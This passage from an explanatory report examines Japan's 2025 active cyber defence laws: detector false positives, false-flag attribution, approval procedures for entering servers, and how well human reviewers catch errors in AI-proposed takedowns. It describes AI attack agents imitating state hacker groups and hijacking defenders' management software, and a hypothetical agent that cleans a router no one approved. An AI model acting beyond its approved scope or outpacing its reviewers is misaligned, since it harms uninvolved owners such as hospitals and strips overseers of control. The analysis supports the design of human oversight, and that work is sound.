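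This happens because harmless machines outnumber source servers by 999 to one. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the argument about systems that watch for break-ins, and concluded that false alarms are what limits their performance. The base rate is the share of source servers among all the machines screened. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of source servers caught and *f* the share of harmless machines wrongly flagged, the share of flags that are correct is

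*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

A second test helps a great deal. Suppose it detects 95% of source servers, wrongly confirms 1% of harmless machines and is independent of the first. Applied to the 1,989 flagged machines, it leaves about 940 source servers and 10 harmless machines, so about 99% of the list is now correct. About 60 of the original 1,000 source servers have escaped. The result still depends on the base rate:

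| Source servers per million machines | Flags correct after one test | Flags correct after both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99% |
| 100 | 9% | 90% |
| 10 | 1% | 48% |

A detector's published accuracy can mislead if command servers are much rarer among the machines it scans than they were in the test. In the test by Alam and colleagues, 98.8% of the flags were correct, but 40% of the machines were command servers. That works out to about five wrong flags among the 800 harmless servers, a false-positive rate of roughly 0.6%. Among a million machines with 1,000 command servers, the same method would produce about 750 correct flags and 6,000 wrong ones, so only one flag in nine would be correct. This is a rough estimate because it rests on about five errors. The real false-positive rate may be lower, since the harmless servers in the test included decoys and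 services that tend to echo back whatever they receive.

Investigators can raise the share of correct flags by probing only addresses they already have reason to suspect. An address that an infected computer contacts every minute, for example, is far more likely to be a command server than a random address. If command servers made up 0.75% of the machines in a block, as they did in the historical records for Mirai, nearly half of the probing method's flags would be correct, instead of one in nine.

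The calculation for two tests also assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose both tests use the same list of bad addresses, and cloud companies have since given 200 of those addresses to new customers. The detector flags all 200, and the second test confirms them. It also confirms about eight of the other 799 false positives. Together, the two tests then flag 208 harmless machines instead of 10, and only 82% of their identifications are correct.

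Alam and colleagues accepted a server as malicious only if at least three security engines agreed, which is normal practice. But if the companies behind three engines have copied the same report, their agreement adds nothing to it, and the copying is easy to miss. A pattern in the victim's traffic and a reply from the suspect server are better evidence together, because they come from different places and usually go wrong for different reasons. An AI agent that runs both tests and writes the summary raises the same concern, since a mistaken assumption early in its work can affect everything after it.

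### One address, many users

Many users can share one internet address, and many wrong decisions start with the assumption that it belongs to one machine with one user. On shared hosting, a single server may hold hundreds of small websites. If an attacker breaks into one of them and runs a command program there, a detector can correctly flag the server, but this does not justify shutting down the whole machine, which would take the other websites offline too.

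Mobile and broadband companies often put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address because addresses of the older type, IPv4, are scarce. In *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) studied requests to one of the world's largest content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors. Fewer than 2% of active IPv4 addresses accounted for more than 40% of the traffic. About 14% of the traffic from heavily shared addresses came from cloud providers, largely because of proxy services, which pass on other people's connections. A cloud address in a victim's records may therefore belong to a proxy with thousands of ordinary users.

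The paper's method of spotting addresses shared by many people could serve as a simple check before any action against an address. One household's traffic is erratic, but the combined traffic of many people rises and falls smoothly over the day. The method needs only the number of requests per hour, so it also works on encrypted traffic. The pattern becomes reliable only with about 75 subscribers behind an address, so the method would not protect everybody and would probably miss a small clinic.

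Reassigned addresses cause a different error, because the evidence is out of date. With hijacked machines such as the Osaka router, the evidence may be correct and current, and the mistake would be to treat the household as the attacker or to assume that nobody would be affected if the router stopped working.

### Deliberate deception

Attackers also plant false evidence. In January 2022, attackers defaced Ukrainian government websites and wiped computers with a program called WhisperGate. They left messages on the websites in Ukrainian, Russian and Polish that made them look like Polish hackers. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025) describes how investigators instead attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence, though they disagreed about which group within it was responsible. Microsoft at first gave the attackers a temporary label, and in April 2023 linked them to a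 newly named group, Cadet Blizzard. The security company ESET named another group, Sandworm, "with varying degrees of confidence".

The Polish disguise therefore failed, at least with these investigators. But Microsoft took more than a year to decide who was responsible, and a government that had needed to name the culprit within hours would have had much less evidence. The case also shows why a single clue chosen by the attacker, such as the language of a message, should count for little.

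AI may help attackers imitate other groups more convincingly and with less effort. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the published profiles of five state-linked groups, three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean, and told the agents to imitate those groups while attacking simulated networks. The agents broke into a simulated company network in all ten attempts. Depending on the group, between 55% and 80% of the techniques they used there appeared in that group's profile. In the early stages, all five imitations used the same scanning and password-guessing techniques, so an analyst who saw only the start of an attack could not have told them apart.

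The results support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that techniques can no longer reliably identify an attacker. The researchers measured overlap with lists of techniques, and did not test whether experienced analysts would name the wrong group. The agents also did not use custom malware or encrypted command channels, which analysts can use to tell real groups apart. Models might help expose such imitations. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) includes a task in which a model must decide whether a clue is intentionally misleading. It would still be unwise to blame a state because an attack resembles its earlier ones.

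Imitating another group mainly misleads people who want to know who is responsible. A simpler way to get a government to disable the wrong machine is to relay an attack through it. Suppose the attacker breaks into a hospital's appointment server and runs the Osaka attack through it. Every test of participation would correctly show that the server is taking part, because it is sending commands to the electricity company's computer. If the server has an ordinary cloud address, the registration record lists the cloud company, not the hospital. Disabling the server could interrupt care, and the attacker could publicise the result. The example is hypothetical, but it requires only the kind of relaying that attackers already do.

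An attacker may not need to break into a device to make it look like the source of an attack. One of the servers in the Confetti Magic case held tools for an amplification attack, in which the sender forges the victim's address on small requests to thousands of badly configured devices. The devices then send much larger replies to the victim, whose records show them as the sources. Investigators can guard against the simplest forgeries by giving more weight to connections in which both sides exchanged data, because a sender who forges an address normally doesn't receive the replies.

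In the experiments by Balassone and colleagues, the attacking agent broke into the company network ten times. In eight of those break-ins, it took over Velociraptor, the software the defenders used to manage their own computers, and sent its commands through it. A detector looking for the machine that controlled the infected computers would have pointed to the defenders' own server.

A false-positive rate measured on ordinary harmless machines does not apply to a machine that an attacker has prepared to test positive. A hijacked hospital server could test positive on both tests in the base-rate example, however independent they are, because both check only whether it takes part in the attack. Protecting the server requires a separate check of who uses it and what depends on it, which is difficult to do from outside. An attacker who knows that the defender acts automatically on a positive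 result can plan the attack accordingly.

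## Who must approve action in Japan

In Japan, even when there is evidence against a server, a specially designated officer must judge that the danger is serious and urgent before anyone may enter it. The Oversight Commission must normally approve the operation in advance. If the server is abroad, the officer must also consult the foreign minister. The National Security Council, a group of senior ministers chaired by the prime minister, must also discuss how to respond to the attacks.

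### Two Acts and their start dates

The rules come from two Acts that the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed on 16 May 2025. *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (National Cybersecurity Office, 2025) explains both. Act 42 deals mainly with information. It requires operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents, allows the government to collect communications data, and creates the Oversight Commission. Act 43 amends existing laws, and its changes to the laws on the police and the Self-Defense Forces (SDF) create the power to enter servers.

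| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Oversight Commission |
| 1 October 2026 | Incident reporting by infrastructure operators; access and neutralisation by the police and the SDF |
| 23 November 2027 | Government collection and analysis of communications data |

This timetable has not changed. The Acts set only deadlines, counted from promulgation on 23 May 2025: one year for the Commission, 18 months for reporting and neutralisation, and 30 months for communications data. In March 2026 the cabinet chose 1 October, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct*, and the powers took effect that day. In May 2026, the ruling party's cybersecurity headquarters still expected the laws to be fully in force in autumn 2027 (*国家安全保障戦略等改定や日本成長戦略策定に向けた提言*, 2026). The date in November 2027 is about as late as Act 42 allows, so a further delay would need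 a new law.

The reporting duty applies only to designated operators. At the end of July 2025 there were 257 of them in 15 sectors, including 48 electricity companies and 64 financial institutions. They must tell the government which important computer products they use and report break-ins. Recorded Future notes that they have six months to register systems they already had. An operator that fails to report and then ignores an order to do so faces a fine of up to 2 million yen (about $12,600). The designated operators include LY Corporation, which runs the messaging service LINE, and the payment company PayPay, but most online services are not designated, as Jxck points out.

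### What Article 6-2 requires

Act 43 adds Article 6-2 to the Police Duties Execution Act, which already lets officers take a knife from someone who is threatening people, or enter a house without permission when they hear screams. Japanese lawyers call this immediate enforcement, meaning that the police act at once against a danger, without first issuing an order and going to court if the person refuses. Jxck explains that remote neutralisation falls into the same category, so the police do not need a warrant for it.

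Only officers designated by the head of the National Police Agency can use the power. They come from the agency and the prefectural police forces, and must have the necessary knowledge and ability. The officer must have found traffic or a program that is being used for a cyberattack, or that the officer suspects is being used for one. The need to act must also be urgent because there is a risk of serious harm to people's lives, bodies or property if nobody does.

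This test is broader than the public debate about state-backed hackers suggests. It applies regardless of who is behind the attack, and harm to property counts, so large-scale theft by ordinary criminals could meet it. The article also covers any computer that sends or receives the harmful traffic or stores the harmful program. In the Osaka case, it would cover the command server, the hijacked home router and even the electricity company's own infected computer.

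The officer can order the machine's manager, or someone else connected with it, to delete the program, or can delete it directly. The article does not require the officer to try the order first. It limits the officer to measures that are normally necessary to prevent the harm and work over a network, and it forbids needless disruption of anyone's legitimate business.

Connecting to the server to examine its programs counts as part of the measure. Officers therefore need approval before they look inside, and the Commission has to decide using evidence the officers gathered from outside. Article 6-2 does not specify whether officers must go back to the Commission if they learn only after logging in that the server belongs to, for example, a hospital.

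Stricter rules apply unless there are reasonable grounds to believe that the server is in Japan, so officers must treat a server whose location is unknown as foreign. Only officers of the National Police Agency may act against it, and they must first consult the foreign minister through the head of the agency. The article does not expressly require the minister's consent, but the officer must attach the result of the consultation to the request for the Commission's approval, so the Commission would know about any objection.

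The Commission approves a request if it considers that the operation satisfies the article. The Commission has a chair and four members, whom the prime minister appoints with the consent of both houses of the Diet. Act 43 provides for the pay of both full-time and part-time members, so some of the five may not work every day. The Commission must approve justified requests for communications data "without delay", but Article 6-2 sets no comparable standard for requests to enter a server.

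An officer can act without approval if, for a special reason, there is no time to obtain it. The article's example is harmful traffic that is already reaching an important computer and is causing, or may cause, serious disruption there. Important computers are those of the government, local authorities, infrastructure operators and some defence contractors. The officer must notify the Commission promptly afterwards. If the Commission finds fault with the operation, it can recommend, but not order, that the police chief take corrective steps. The article does not mention compensation for an owner whose machine stops working.

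Officers must also tell the server's manager what they have done, without delay, unless this would make it harder to prevent the harm or they do not know where the manager is. The second exception may apply often, because officers may know only which company hosts the server. Telling the hosting company is enough only if the police count it as the manager.

### When the Self-Defense Forces can act

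The police normally handle these operations, even when the server is abroad. Under Article 81-3 of the Self-Defense Forces Act, the prime minister can order the SDF to act after someone outside Japan has carried out an especially organised and planned attack on an important computer. Three conditions must all be met:

1. There is a high risk that the computer will stop working or work badly, with effects that are hard to repair and that seriously endanger the country and its people.
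2. Preventing this requires special technology or information that the SDF has.
3. The National Public Safety Commission, which oversees the National Police Agency, has asked for the SDF's help or agreed to it.

The National Cybersecurity Office describes these as attacks by groups backed by a foreign government. The article is broader, since it refers only to organised attacks by people outside Japan. The prime minister would therefore not need to prove that a state was responsible, which can take more than a year, as the WhisperGate case showed.

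The order must specify the attack, the computers to protect, the measures, the period and how the units will work with the police. The SDF must carry out the operation jointly with the police. SDF personnel then have the Article 6-2 powers with nearly the same restrictions, and the defence minister takes the place of the police chief. They must still consult the foreign minister about a foreign server and ask the Oversight Commission for approval.

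SDF personnel can also use these powers, without an order from the prime minister, when their job is to protect the SDF's own computers. They can protect the computers of American forces in Japan too, if those forces ask and the defence minister considers it necessary.

### The National Security Council and the response policy

Articles 6-2 and 81-3 do not specify how ministries should choose which attackers to act against. The National Security Council (2025) settled this on 26 December 2025 in a guideline, *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針*. The Council first discusses a response policy, and the police or the SDF then carry out individual operations under that policy.

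The guideline is written for cyberattack campaigns, in which one actor repeatedly attacks the same organisations or sector over a period, using the same methods or servers. When officials see a campaign or signs of one, the National Security Secretariat, which supports the Council, drafts a policy with the National Cybersecurity Office and the ministries concerned. After the Council discusses the policy, the National Cybersecurity Office decides whether the police, the SDF or both will deal with a given server. The Council can revise the policy as the campaign changes, and ministers report to the Council after operations.

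The number of approvals depends mostly on where the server is and who acts:

| Situation | Who enters the server | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Server in Japan, no national security concern | A designated police officer | Approval by the Oversight Commission; direction by the police chief |
| Server in Japan, national security concern | Usually a designated police officer | The same, after the Council discusses a response policy |
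| Server abroad or in an unknown place | A designated officer of the National Police Agency | The Council discusses a response policy; consultation with the foreign minister; approval by the Oversight Commission; direction by the head of the agency |
| Server abroad, SDF ordered to act | SDF personnel, jointly with the police | The same steps, with direction by the defence minister; also the three conditions of Article 81-3, and an order that the Council and the cabinet have approved |

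The response policy resembles pre-authorisation because ministers agree to act against a campaign before they know every server in it. However, the Council approves only the general approach, and the later steps still apply, including the Commission's approval of the measure itself.

### One foreign server from report to deletion

Suppose the command server in the Osaka case is in a data centre abroad. The electricity company is a designated operator, so it reports the break-in. Government analysts compare its report with information from other victims and foreign partners, and find that the same group is attacking several electricity companies with the same tools. The National Security Council discusses a response policy for the campaign. The National Cybersecurity Office then assigns this server to the police.

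A designated officer at the National Police Agency sets out the evidence, likely harm, reason for urgency and proposed measure. The agency's head consults the foreign minister, who checks whether international law permits the operation. The officer sends the result of the consultation to the Oversight Commission with the request for approval. If the Commission approves, the officer logs in to the server remotely, for example through a security weakness. The National Cybersecurity Office expects a hijacked server to usually have such a weakness, since the attacker got in, unless the attacker has closed it. The officer looks at the installed programs, then stops or deletes the harmful one or changes the settings to keep the attacker out. Afterwards the officer notifies the server's manager, and the minister who chairs the National Public Safety Commission reports the operation to the Council.

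No figures seem to have been published on how long this process takes. Part of it can happen in advance, since one response policy can cover many servers and, under the guideline, ministries are to settle practical questions as soon as the policy exists. For later servers in the same campaign, the main steps left are preparing the case, consulting the foreign minister and obtaining the Commission's approval.

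If the server begins sending commands that shut down the electricity company's control systems before the officer has applied to the Commission, the officer can act without the Commission's prior approval and notify it afterwards. The exception for urgency covers only that approval. Article 6-2 makes no exception to the consultation with the foreign minister, and the officer still acts under the direction of the head of the agency. The guideline has no exception for urgency either, so the Council would have to meet first if it had no policy for the campaign. Even in an emergency, several people have to make decisions before anyone enters a foreign server.

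There are fewer checks on urgent action against machines inside Japan. If the harmful traffic comes from the hijacked home router and the case does not concern national security, one officer and a police chief can make the decision on their own. Jxck is right that the exception gives the police considerable discretion, though they have more of it over machines in Japan than over machines abroad.

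The urgent exception could also become routine. If attackers with AI regularly finish before the Commission can answer, officials could argue in most cases that there was no time to ask. The Diet should be able to see this in the figures that the Commission must give it. According to the National Cybersecurity Office, these include how many approvals officers requested and received, and how many times they notified the Commission after acting. A high share of notifications would mean that officers usually acted without prior approval.

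Outsiders will otherwise learn little, because the police do not announce individual operations, according to Jxck. Victims cannot start the process either. In October an intruder placed malicious programs on customers' servers at a GMO Internet Group cloud service that many people use for automated currency trading. The company shut down the whole service, and the attack may have affected 26,739 servers, according to 岡田 (2026), in *「お名前.com デスクトップクラウド」不正プログラム設置で全プラン停止 FX用VPS、2万6739サーバに影響か*. GMO asked for active cyber defence, and people argued publicly about whether it counted as critical infrastructure. Jxck thinks that argument missed the point, because a victim reports the crime and the police decide how to respond, just as a burgled household does not choose which houses the police search. Later that month the government said that it would disable computers that attacks come from, according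 to Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an*. A lack of news about operations since then does not mean that there have been none.

### Where automation could fit

Act 42 requires software to sort communications data before any person sees it. The software must pick out the data that appears to concern an attack, using criteria fixed when the Commission approves the collection, and must delete the rest immediately. Article 6-2 of the other Act gives a named class of officers the power to enter a server, and does not mention software.

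Software can still do much of the work before an officer decides. In *先進的サイバー防御機能・分析能力強化*, the Cabinet Office (2026) added two aims to a state research programme. One is to develop ways to find attackers' real servers quickly and accurately, and the other is to develop a way to stop malware already inside a system when signs of an attack appear. The programme, which also covers encryption, can spend up to 40.6 billion yen (about $256 million) over five years. The ruling party's cybersecurity headquarters has also asked for AI to be used in handling incidents. Article 6-2 seems to allow all of this, because it does not specify how an officer must become aware of harmful traffic.

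In November 2026 the government presented a more specific plan to the ruling parties. The SDF would use AI in peacetime for threat hunting, the search for intruders who are already inside a network but have not yet set off an alarm. So far the SDF has done this only in its own systems. Newtalk's *日本擬擴大自衛隊職權 平時也能用AI防基礎設施網攻* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports that the SDF's cyber unit would also search the systems of electricity, telecommunications and financial companies that asked for help. AI would look for malware, traces of a break-in and unusual traffic. To examine a company's records, the SDF would still need the company's consent and an independent body's approval. The government wants to include the plan in the security strategy documents it is due to revise by the end of the year, and does not intend to change the law for it.

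The SDF would also use AI to help gather information and assess the risk of attacks, so that it can judge and respond faster. As Newtalk describes the plan, AI would not enter servers or approve entry. But assessing risk is close to applying the legal test, because an officer who wants to use Article 6-2 must decide whether serious harm is likely and whether the need is urgent. The officer would remain legally responsible for that judgement even if an AI system had already scored the threat.

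Automating the entry itself is harder to reconcile with the text. An officer who runs a program to delete malware from a server is presumably still the one taking the measure, since every remote operation uses software. The same is probably true if the Commission approves a list of 400 infected routers in Japan and the officer supervises a program that cleans them one by one. The officer would then be a human on the loop, working within limits that other people had set in advance.

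The case would be different if an AI agent found a 401st router during the run and cleaned that one too. No officer would have noticed the harmful traffic or judged the danger, and the Commission would not have considered that router. The agent's operators might reply that the Commission had approved action on all routers with this program on them. Article 6-2 does not specify whether a request may describe a class of machines or must name each one, so the scope for pre-authorisation depends largely on what the Commission accepts. If the 401st router were abroad, a general approval would also have to satisfy the duty to consult the foreign minister. A botnet can span dozens of countries, and one consultation probably could not cover countries that nobody had yet identified.

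Article 6-2 appears to rule out full automation. The urgent exception removes the wait for the Commission but still requires an officer. A government that wanted a fully automated system would probably have to ask the Diet to amend the article. Iida promised to keep people involved in the final decision, but the law already requires this, at least for operations against individual servers.

### Secrecy of communications

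The main domestic objection concerns the data the government will use to find servers. Japan's constitution guarantees the secrecy of communications, but from November 2027 the government will be able to collect traffic without the senders' consent. This applies to traffic between Japan and other countries, and to traffic that passes through Japan between two foreign countries. The volume of this transit traffic is large because most cables across the Pacific connect through Japan.

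When the cabinet fixed the October start date, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said officials would analyse only "mechanical data" under the supervision of an independent committee, Jiji Press reported. Mechanical data means information that is not the essential content of a message. Officials may analyse internet addresses, times, amounts of traffic and commands to computers, but not the text or subject line of an email or the words of a phone call. Email addresses also count as mechanical data, though officials must process them so that they do not identify anyone.

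This answer is only partly reassuring, because times and addresses can reveal who is in contact with whom even if nobody reads the messages. The sorting rule gives better protection than the definition, because officials should see only data that appears to be connected with an attack. But that protection depends on how narrowly officials draw the sorting criteria, which outsiders are unlikely to see. The lower house added a clause that limits the use of the powers to the minimum necessary and forbids undue restriction of the secrecy of communications. It also added a requirement to review the system about three years after the data powers start. An official who misuses or leaks a database of collected data can go to prison for up to four years.

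These powers do not cover communications that begin and end in Japan, but that may change before the powers take effect. On 6 November Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers to consider revising the laws, and three days later the government and the ruling parties began serious discussions about monitoring domestic traffic. Jiji Press (2026), in *Japan Mulling Expanding Cyberdefense Monitoring to Domestic Comms*, reports that ruling party members consider the present powers too narrow to prevent attacks. Kihara said only that the discussions were about strengthening the government's ability to gather information. The government was still examining the idea on 2 December, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Regierung will das Kommunikationsgeheimnis im Kampf gegen Cyberangriffe aufweichen*.

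The Osaka case gives the proposal some support. The attacker's last relay is a home router in Japan, so the traffic from the router to the electricity company is domestic, and the government could not collect it without consent even after November 2027. But it could collect the traffic between the router and the foreign machine that controls it, which may be enough to find the next server in the chain. Supporters of the change would need to show how often this foreign traffic is not enough. The drawback of the change is that it would open much more of the ordinary communication between people in Japan to collection.

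### The charge of pre-emptive attack

A second constitutional objection is that entering and disabling a foreign server before an attack has caused damage can look like a pre-emptive strike. Article 9 of the constitution renounces the use of force as a means of settling international disputes, and Japanese governments have long described their defence policy as exclusively defensive. The senior figure who compared the new powers with the ability to hit enemy bases made it easier to see such action as a pre-emptive strike.

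The government treats these operations as the prevention of harm, not as the use of force. The 2022 National Security Strategy introduced them for serious attacks that fall short of an armed attack. Act 43 puts the basic power in a police law, which the SDF also rely on. If an operation would infringe another country's sovereignty, the government intends to rely on justifications in international law such as necessity. Necessity requires, among other things, that no other means of protection exists.

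The wording of the law partly supports the government. The police can act before any damage occurs, but only if they have found, or have reason to suspect, harmful traffic or a harmful program. Article 81-3 is stricter because the prime minister can give the order only after an attack has taken place, although a break-in that prepares for later damage might count as an attack. Neither article lets officers disable a foreign server merely because its owner may become hostile. But Japan itself chose to classify the operation as police work, and the country where the server is located does not have to accept that classification, especially if the people entering the server are soldiers.

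## What a human reviewer can check

How much an officer or the Oversight Commission can check before an operation depends on what the file contains, how long they have, and how many other files are waiting.

Suppose an AI system investigates a campaign like the one in the Osaka case and proposes deleting a malicious program from 700 servers, and 14 of the proposals are wrong. Six addresses have passed to new customers since the system collected its evidence. Four servers belong to security testers who use the same tools as the attackers. Three are shared machines where the deletion would take other customers' websites offline, and one is a hospital's appointment server that the attackers are using as a relay.

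### Four ways to arrange approval

| Arrangement | What the person knows | Time to decide | Errors the person can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | The evidence about one server | As long as the queue allows | Any error that the file reveals |
| A person approves a campaign plan and software acts within it | The malicious program, the types of server and the limits, but not the individual servers | Hours or days, before the software starts | Errors that the person foresees and writes a rule against |
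| Software acts unless a person stops it | A running list of actions and alarms | Seconds or minutes | Repeats of an error that has already become visible |
| Software acts and people review afterwards | The outcome, including complaints from owners | No fixed limit | Only errors in later operations, though some damage may be reversible |

A person who approves each action has a chance to catch all 14 errors only if each file contains the fact that makes the proposal wrong. An officer who sees only traffic records would approve action against the hospital's server, because the records correctly show it taking part in the attack. The officer also cannot choose an option that the system left out. If a file proposes only deletion, for example, the officer may not learn that the hosting company would have switched the server off. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), a website about military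 affairs, distinguishes this problem from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. A commander with automation bias sees the alternatives but gives them too little weight, whereas even a careful commander cannot consider alternatives that the system has removed.

Approving a plan is a form of pre-authorisation. An official could allow the software to remove one known program, on condition that it confirms each address in the hour before it acts, skips shared machines, enters no more than 50 servers a day and stops after two weeks. If the software can apply these rules reliably, they prevent nine of the 14 errors, six involving reassigned addresses and three involving shared machines. The testers and the hospital would probably still be affected, because the official did not think to exclude them.

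People may examine plans more carefully than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its AI programming agent, reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. This does not prove that users find more dangers in plans, since they may reject a plan just to get a different design. A reviewer can also wrongly assume that the agent will follow its plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. An official who approves a plan for 700 servers therefore needs software separate from the agent to enforce the plan's limits.

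If the software acts unless someone stops it, and takes one minute per server, it finishes all 700 in under 12 hours. A reviewer who needs 30 minutes per server can examine 23 in that time, and those 23 would more likely than not include none of the 14 errors. In practice the reviewer would watch for signs of trouble. If websites went offline after action against one shared machine, the reviewer could stop the run before it reached the other two. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term oversight saturation for agents acting faster than people can review, and warns that this can go on for a long time before any visible failure.

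People who review an operation afterwards often know the most, because by then, for example, an affected hospital has complained or security testers mistaken for attackers have explained who they are. Reviewers can restore a service or correct a rule, but they cannot undo harm that has already happened, such as a patient missing an appointment.

### The workload and the reviewer's error rate

If each review takes 30 minutes, reviewing 700 proposals takes 350 hours, or almost nine working weeks for one person. Ten reviewers could finish in about a week, which may still be too slow if attackers move servers every few days.

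The benefit of review depends on how many of the 14 errors the reviewers catch. If they catch 80%, about three wrong actions go ahead. If they mostly follow the AI and catch 20%, about 11 go ahead, although the government has paid for the same 350 hours. Cutting the time to three minutes per file reduces the total to 35 hours, but a reviewer working that fast is unlikely to catch 80% of the errors.

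Reviewers also reject some correct proposals. In a calculation in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), having an analyst review every alert reduced the probability that a false alarm led to action from 12.6% to 0.7%. It also reduced the share of attacks detected from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the calculation assumed that the analyst recognises only 90% of real attacks. At the same rate, a reviewer would wrongly reject about 69 of the 686 correct proposals in the example. Missing 69 attack servers to spare 11 harmless ones may be worthwhile if the harmless ones include a hospital's.

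Errors are also rare in this example. With 14 in 700 files, a reviewer meets one in every 50, or about one every 25 hours of work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A better detector could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder for people to catch.

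### What experiments have found

In the experiment closest to this work, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) asked 167 professional security analysts to sort a queue of 25 emails each into malicious and harmless. One group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, a control group of 52 had no AI, and a third group received emails that the agent had already sorted but did not know this. The researchers planted two wrong verdicts in each queue, calling one harmless email malicious and one malicious email harmless. They told the first group that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were right 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts 95% of the time.

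| Email with a wrong AI verdict | Analysts with AI who got it wrong | Analysts without AI who got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, but the AI called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, but the AI called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

The difference for harmless emails was not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that the analysts were not rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts. But they accepted more than half of the wrong ones. The AI may not have made the analysts worse at this part of the task, but they were not good at it without the AI either. If reviewers caught only 46% of the errors among the 700 servers, seven or eight wrong actions would go ahead.

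The AI clearly did more harm when it wrongly called a malicious email harmless than when it made the opposite mistake. This matters for server operations because the file about a server also contains reassurances, such as a statement that nobody else uses the machine. If officials trust such statements as readily as the analysts trusted a "harmless" verdict, they are likely to miss the hospital that also uses it. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

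People approving many small actions did much worse. In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks with its agent, and during each session the researchers replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If reviewers rejected wrong server actions at the overall rate of 13.6%, about 12 of the 14 would go ahead.

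An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding the human reviewers would have caught only six more out of 1,053. These results do not apply directly to server operations. The testers had no files of their own at stake, and they answered prompts in the middle of other work instead of spending half an hour on each. Dangerous commands can also be recognised from their text, but a command that deletes a program looks the same whether the server belongs to a criminal or a hospital. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with the check, but it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

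Military studies are more encouraging. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. The cadets then received advice that they thought came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, in nine countries. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those figures include trials in which the advice was right, and the researchers estimate from a statistical model that when it was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

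The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the researchers cannot prove it. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets also had higher practice scores (77% against 52%), although the analysis adjusts for those scores. The rates count only people who abandoned their own answer, so they leave out anyone who was already wrong and felt reassured when the AI agreed. This omission matters because an officer who opens a file on an unfamiliar server usually has no answer of their own to abandon.

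A larger experiment suggests that soldiers may trust AI too little. *Black Box Warfare*, whose summary Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. They were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from AI than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with two colleagues, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that it found no automation bias and that more detailed information removed the gap. He warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. Comparing trust in two sources also does not measure how often people notice a wrong recommendation, since an officer who distrusts AI in general might reject good proposals and still approve bad ones.

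### Explanations, confidence scores and forced delay

There is only weak evidence that reviewers catch more errors when the AI explains itself. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after they read explanations, but they were no more accurate than with the AI's prediction alone. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a study in which analysts made little use of a deployed tool for explaining AI decisions, and the tool did not improve their accuracy.

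*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A copy of a server's reply to a probe, with the time and the expected reply beside it, might make checking that easy, but a paragraph arguing that the server's traffic is typical of an attack tool would not.

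Reviewers also need to be able to disagree easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from AI. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort. If an officer can approve an entry with one click but has to write a page to reject it, the form encourages approval.

The evidence for confidence scores is somewhat better. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that displaying the AI's confidence helped people follow its advice when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong, while written explanations had little effect. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they learned that the source of the advice had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they learned that it was still being tested. Members of the public responded almost the same way in both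 cases.

A system's stated confidence can also mislead a reviewer. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 58 non-experts looked for phishing emails or network intrusions with help from a language model. The help improved their results overall, but they accepted confident answers more readily whether or not the answers were correct. A score of 98% is informative only if proposals with that score are right about 98% of the time. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how such signals affect security analysts. The score also has to be about the question the officer is deciding. The system might report with 98% confidence that the hospital's server is sending malicious commands, and be right, but not have estimated the chance that someone else depends on the machine.

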